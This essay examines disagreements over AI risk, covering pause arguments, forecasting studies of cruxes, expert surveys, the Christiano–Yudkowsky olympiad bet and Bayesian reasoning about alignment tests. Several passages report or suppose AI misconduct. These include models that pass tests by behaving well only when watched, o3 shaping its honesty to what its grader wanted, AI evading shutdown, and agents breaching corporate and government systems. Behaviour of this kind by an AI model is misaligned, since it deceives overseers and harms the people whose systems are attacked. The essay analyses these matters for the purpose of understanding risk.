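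The first row matters more than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 95% of the time. If one company stops alone, the chance of a pause rises to 12%, but the chance that the race ends well without a pause falls by a twentieth of its value. Someone who gives the race a 70% chance of ending well sees the overall chance of a good outcome fall from 72.5% to about 70%. Someone who gives the race a 10% chance sees it rise from 18.5% to nearly 20%. They agree about the effects of stopping but disagree about whether the company should stop. Under these numbers, stopping improves the overall chance only if the race has less than about a 30% chance of ending well.

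If Mowshowitz is right about Plan C, even the optimist should want some people to resign, since nothing would be lost by it. Coxon's resignation is the best test so far. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls it the tipping point for the shift in opinion that followed, and in *The Curve Bends You* he describes politicians and company staff suddenly paying attention. Amodei's essay came within a week of the resignation. But the attack on Hugging Face had come before it, and in July Amodei and leading researchers at rival companies had already signed a statement asking for the option to slow down. Coxon may have spoken just when people were ready to listen. If so, a later resignation would achieve less.

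His departure is also weak evidence of how much resignations would harm Plan C, because he worked on making models more capable and had been at Anthropic for only four months. Losing Anthropic's alignment researchers would do more harm, since Plan C depends on them most.

### Restraint at a company in the lead

Plan C needs a leading company that will stop when necessary. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but its record on this has been disputed. It had promised to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, but it removed the promise in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reviews a critic's complaints, including this change, the company's spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model, refusing to sell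 to Chinese-owned companies and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz agreed that these were costly.

Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has given up revenue for safety, and it has also withdrawn a promise that could have made it lose its lead. Amodei's theory that a leading company can pull others towards better practices explains the difference. By that reasoning, falling behind is bad for safety, so the company can justify almost any sacrifice except giving up its lead, which Plan C will eventually require.

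Even a company that kept its word might have too little time for safety research. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it thinks it can control. In Gan's scenario, the safety research took at least 17 months. A company with a one-month lead could finish that research only if its rivals also paused, or if AI made the research about 17 times as fast without speeding up rivals' capabilities work as much.

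## What evidence would settle the disagreement

Alexander and Mowshowitz would disagree less if they knew how a race led by careful companies would end. Most of the other disputes also depend on estimates of things that nobody has measured. A few of the questions listed at the 2011 Singularity Summit workshop have been answered in the fifteen years since.

### The questions of 2011

One question was whether neuroscience helps AI progress more than it helps brain emulation. AI has since advanced much further than emulation with little help from detailed brain research, so the answer no longer affects which comes first.

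Workshop participants also asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on friendly AI slowly. No government has tried, so the only evidence is about whether governments are willing to. By late 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to limit AI development.

We don't yet know how hard it is to create friendly AI, and people disagree even about what the evidence so far means. Today's chatbots understand fairly well what people mean by harm or by a reasonable request. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should count against MIRI's early pessimism, because some of MIRI's old examples were about machines that misread what people want. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the difficulty was making it care. If he did expect that, the chatbots' understanding gives him no reason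 to change his mind.

### Forecasters look for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has made the most careful search for cruxes about AI risk. In 2022 it held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead, tried to persuade each other, with little success. The median expert put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

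Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, released in March 2024. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

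The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to give AI attention after GPT-4. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

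The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows some of the median answers. For comparison, the sceptics started at 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics | Chance it happens: concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
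|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts picked by the concerned group agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
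| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The question of whether AI could evade shutdown was the best one for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found that AI had this ability, and the concerned would become a little less worried if several more years passed without it.

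Arithmetic partly explains why no single question does better. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so a confident sceptic cannot consistently expect to be persuaded. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

In 2023 neither side thought it would matter much if AI solved new mathematics problems by 2030, and the concerned group's median answer was slightly lower if it did. Christiano called the surge of AI mathematics in October 2026 an "extremely alarming warning shot" in a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He wasn't in the study, and its participants spent only about ten minutes on this question. Still, the contrast suggests that people are poor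 at predicting which events will change their minds, so a list of cruxes drawn up in advance may leave out the ones that matter.

Another of the study's questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI of their own after it sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance by 2030, and something close to it has already happened. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, and OpenAI said it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns. Pausing training isn't quite the same as disabling a system, but even if the event had happened exactly as described, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI would have risen only to 0.20%.

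### A disagreement about time and about default outcomes

The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make most lives miserable. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450.

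They also differed about which outcome needs explaining. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who knows nothing about the steps and gives each of six a 50% chance would put the chance of extinction at under 2% using the sceptics' method and over 98% using the other. No forecasting question about 2030 will show which list is the right starting point.

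This study examined disagreement between people who accept the danger and people who doubt it, but most disputes over friendly AI and its alternatives are among people who accept it. Two concerned participants who both put the risk at 25% might still have disagreed about whether to fund brain emulation or campaign for a halt. Nobody has run a comparable study on that choice. Such a study might go better, because an event can change which path looks best without changing anyone's estimate of the overall risk.

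### What surveys of experts add

Surveys cover more people in less depth. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control and switch off or as an agent that may become uncontrollable and develop a drive to preserve itself. These views are close to the positions that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, respectively, took in 2012.

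"Instrumental convergence" is the usual name for Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, but only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism about these risks may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

The data only weakly support this. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also come before familiarity, since people who are frightened of AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would know the vocabulary anyway.

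Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three were different warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extreme risks. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no clear difference between the readings. Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but the forecasters' eight weeks of discussion didn't change opinions much either. If the sceptics held their views mainly out of ignorance, one of the two should have changed their minds more.

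Larger surveys can also mislead when a headline leaves out the definition of "catastrophe". In June 2026, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reported on a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that, without further precautions, 18 of these were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, this estimate covers the period up to 2030. But "catastrophe" included financial losses above $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without threatening anyone's survival. The survey gives governments a reason to prepare for several kinds of harm, but it provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence could be friendly.

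*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the extreme risk itself that range from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Some of this spread may come from asking for a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die with a star on one face, no star on two faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Two people with the same knowledge could report either figure and appear to disagree about the die.

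### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in writing how abruptly AI would improve, and MIRI published the conversations. Christiano had proposed an economic test in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so people would get an unmistakable warning.

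Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly normal until shortly before the end. He pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to moon landings. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, he argued, so they are less likely to stumble on a large gain that everybody had missed.

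Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected similar things in the near term. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky put at least 16% on it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The tournament forecasters of 2022 had been further off, with the superforecasters expecting this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

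Yudkowsky won, but the bet could not have settled much. Both men thought an AI winning gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who trusted their views equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person's confidence in Christiano's view should have risen only from 50% to 52%. A better bet would have been on something that one of them strongly expected and the other nearly ruled out.

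The result is also ambiguous evidence about whether progress is abrupt. Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024, so the last step was small, as Christiano's view would suggest, even though it came sooner than he expected. The result is almost no evidence about friendliness, because a machine could prove theorems whether its goal was to help people or to make paperclips, and neither man had claimed otherwise.

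The economic test may be more revealing. In late 2026, growth was nowhere near the 19% a year that would double output in four years, yet Christiano now sees a reasonable chance that AI will be much better than people at almost everything within a year. If that happened and output then doubled within a year, his 2018 prediction that a four-year doubling would come first would have failed, because there would have been no time for one. AI capability could still have grown fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, even though the economy gave as little warning as Yudkowsky expected.

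### Easy, intermediate and very hard

Disagreement about how hard alignment is need not stop a company from planning. In March 2023 Anthropic published a statement of its views on safety that divided the possibilities into three broad scenarios:

- **Easy.** Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely enough. The remaining dangers are mostly misuse and social disruption.
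- **Intermediate.** A catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Very hard.** Nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people or choose its values, so people must not build one.

Anthropic said that in the easy scenario it could turn to other harms and to making good use of AI. In the intermediate scenario, it would work on the remaining technical problems. In the very hard one, it would collect evidence that safety methods don't work and warn the world, so that effort could go into preventing dangerous AI. Most of the paths proposed since 2000 make sense in one of these scenarios but look foolish in another. A halt sacrifices a great deal for little benefit if alignment is easy, and having AI do the safety research is hopeless if nobody can align the AI that does it.

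The easy and very hard scenarios may look alike for a long time. If better training produced models that passed even very hard tests, Anthropic wrote, the models might really be aligned, or they might be so good at appearing aligned that nobody could tell. It saw almost no hope of telling these cases apart by other methods, but thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would make the task "merely very difficult". This was a main reason it invested heavily in interpretability. Its interpretability team has since turned away from complete explanations, so the method now looks further from showing which scenario is real than Anthropic had hoped in its 2023 plan.

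### Why passing a test moves opinion so little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why good behaviour persuades so few people:

new odds = old odds × P(passes | good goals) / P(passes | bad goals)

Suppose a model with good goals passes a test 96% of the time, and a model with bad goals that has learned to behave when somebody may be watching passes 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 96/80, or 1.2. After seeing a pass, someone who thought good and bad goals equally likely should put the probability of good goals at about 55%. A pessimist who began at 5% should move to 6%, and an optimist who began at 90% should move to 92%. All three have reasoned correctly from the same result, but they disagree almost as much as before.

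A failure would be more informative. It happens 4% of the time with good goals and 20% of the time with bad ones, so someone who began at even odds that the goals were good would lower that probability to 17%.

Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about six, raising a probability of 50% to 86%. But real tests tend to miss the same models, so later passes add much less evidence.

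People also disagree about the ratio, which is how much more likely a good model is to pass than a bad one. Someone who thinks bad goals usually show up in testing, so that a bad model would pass only 20% of the time, gets a ratio of 4.8. One pass then raises their confidence that the model is good from 50% to 83%. Much of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about this ratio, so experiments on how well a model with known bad goals can hide them may be more useful than another good score from a model nobody understands. In the o3 experiments, honesty depended heavily on what the model thought its grader wanted, which is a reason to expect bad models to pass often.

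Tools that read a model's internal activity could give much better evidence about its goals than tests of behaviour, if they work. Suppose a tool clears 95% of models with good goals but only 10% of those with bad ones. Someone who starts at even odds would be about 90% confident that a model's goals are good after it passes. But if there is a 50% chance that the tool fails on the newest models, clearing bad ones as readily as good ones, the chance of it clearing a bad model rises to about 52%, and a pass would raise that person's confidence only to 64%. Showing that the tool still works on the newest models may therefore matter as much as inventing it.

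### Six cruxes

The table lists six questions on which supporters of the different paths disagree and, for each, the observation most likely to show which side is right. Some of these observations are experiments and political events from the earlier disputes.

| Question | What each side predicts | What would separate them | Possible before the danger arrives? | Known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
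| Do weak systems show the flaws that would be fatal in strong ones? | Christiano: mostly, if researchers look for them. Yudkowsky: many appear only when an AI could win. | Predict a new model's flaws from the previous model, then check | Only in part, because nobody can safely run the last step | Training taught o3 to follow its grader, and researchers could measure it. Nobody knows what stronger systems hide. |
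| Does AI improve abruptly once it does AI research? | Christiano: growth is fast but fairly continuous. Yudkowsky: large jumps are likely. | Track the speed of progress as AI takes over more of the research | Yes, but perhaps only just before | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. |
| Can people check safety research done by AI? | Leike: checking is easier than inventing. Bowkis: the errors that remain are the ones people miss. | Plant subtle errors in AI research and count how many reviewers find | Yes for today's systems, less so for later ones | Agents beat people at reducing faults with a known measure and did badly at open-ended research. |
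| Can an AI without goals keep up with agents? | Bengio: a predictor can be capable enough to guard them. Gwern: agents learn to think better. | Train both with the same computing power and compare them | Yes, if someone pays | Nobody has trained Bengio's design at scale. |
| Can enhanced or copied people arrive in time? | tsvibt: there is a fair chance that AI is slow enough. Critics: AI comes decades earlier. | A mouse emulation that keeps its habits, or large genetic gains in animals | Yes | Neither exists, and forecasts for AI have become much shorter. |
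| Will the United States and China enforce limits? | Supporters of Plan A: yes, if each can verify the other. Sceptics: each would rather win. | Each country admits the other's inspectors to a data centre | Yes | Several company leaders support a slowdown. Neither government has agreed to one. |

People could make most of these observations in time, and a few would take little money or time. A trial inspection of one data centre costs a tiny fraction of what the data centre does. Testing whether reviewers catch errors planted in research papers takes some reviewers and a few weeks. The results of either test could change what a reasonable person recommends, even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same. For instance, someone who learned that reviewers miss most planted errors should put less hope in automated safety research and more in a halt.

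The question about fatal flaws is harder to settle with evidence than the others, and it is the closest to the question about friendly AI raised at the 2011 workshop. Researchers can check whether studying each generation of models helped them anticipate problems in the next, but even ten successes in a row would not show that the method will work for the first system able to take over.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the economist Tim Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters predict AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe small disasters, which may help them judge the risk of large ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

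How much small disasters can tell us about large ones depends on whether they share a cause. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face shares a cause with a possible AI takeover. As he and Wiblin summarise it, the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. People who expect more capable agents to develop these traits will see the attack as an early warning of a takeover attempt, while those who don't will see it as a serious security failure that companies can fix.

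### Who has changed their mind

Several people in these disputes, including Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, have changed their views a great deal. Most of these changes took years, and no single experiment caused them.

Christiano's latest change has had the most attention. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, figures that Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, called relatively modest. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On 9 November, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if AI were developed as fast and as easily as possible.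 He hoped for much better odds because people won't take the fastest route, but he still called the risk exceptionally high. He also said that no such number was based on a quantitative model.

His evidence was mostly about speed. On a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI had done under 2% acceptably a year earlier and now did about 40%. In mathematics, he thought AI had made more progress in October than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way, though he admitted that it is messier and needs more computing power. He now put the chance that AI would speed up its own development in a sustained way at about two in three, with low confidence, up from even odds two months earlier.

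Apart from the timing, Christiano's picture of how things could go wrong is very close to what he might have described in 2016, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano still calls the available fixes promising but partial, which is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view, although he puts his own institute's chance of success nearer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. But he now wants to slow down. He and Yudkowsky have moved closer on what to do without settling how hard alignment is, because someone who expects a solution in ten years and someone who expects none have the same reason to object to superintelligence in two years.

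Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano both times, also shortened his forecast that November, largely because of the progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

Others have become more hopeful about the technical side. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, once had one of the highest reputations on LessWrong. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner now thinks alignment research is going better than expected, but he still puts the probability of doom at 25%.

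### Selection, employers and friends

A person's change of mind is evidence only to the extent that it was caused by something in the world rather than by the people around them. A whole field can also look convinced just because of who chose to join it. Suppose that among 1,000 machine learning students, 100 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 1%. Fifty of the worried students go into safety research, but only ten of the others do. The average estimate is about 4% among all the students and 25% among the safety researchers, although nobody has learned anything. The same process could make the staff of a company that builds AI look calm, because people who think the work is too dangerous either don't apply or leave.

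Engineers with shares in an AI company have a financial reason not to conclude that it should stop. Safety organisations have the opposite incentive, since alarm helps them raise funds. Infobae reports that the technology site Gizmodo raised this point about Christiano's warning, but thought it would be cynical to stop there. Christiano has incentives in both directions, since he runs a safety non-profit and also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. When he joined the board in September, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reported his view that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on a path to an acceptable level of risk. His criticism of his own organisation is harder to dismiss than praise would be, but he may still be wrong about the numbers.

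In the forecasting study, the most informative question due by 2030 for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would have fallen from 25% to 6% if three of five well-known alignment researchers, Christiano among them, had halved theirs. The sceptics' median wouldn't have changed. Rosenberg and colleagues think the forecasters were less likely to be deferring to people whose reasoning they trusted than inferring that those people had probably seen something new.

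Deferring to people you trust is sensible as long as they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each researcher's change of mind has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five independent changes multiply the odds by 32, which raises a probability of 50% to 97%. If four of the five researchers were only following the first, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability should rise only to 67%. Safety researchers read the same forums and often work for the same few organisations, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. The same problem arises when superforecasters discuss their forecasts with each other. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is an easy mistake to make when most of one's friends agree.

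People can partly protect themselves by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Christiano did this before the olympiad bet, writing that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so readers could later check whether he had kept to it. The 22 forecasters did the same for dozens of events. But nearly all of their questions run until 2030, and the three years in Christiano's warning end in November 2029.
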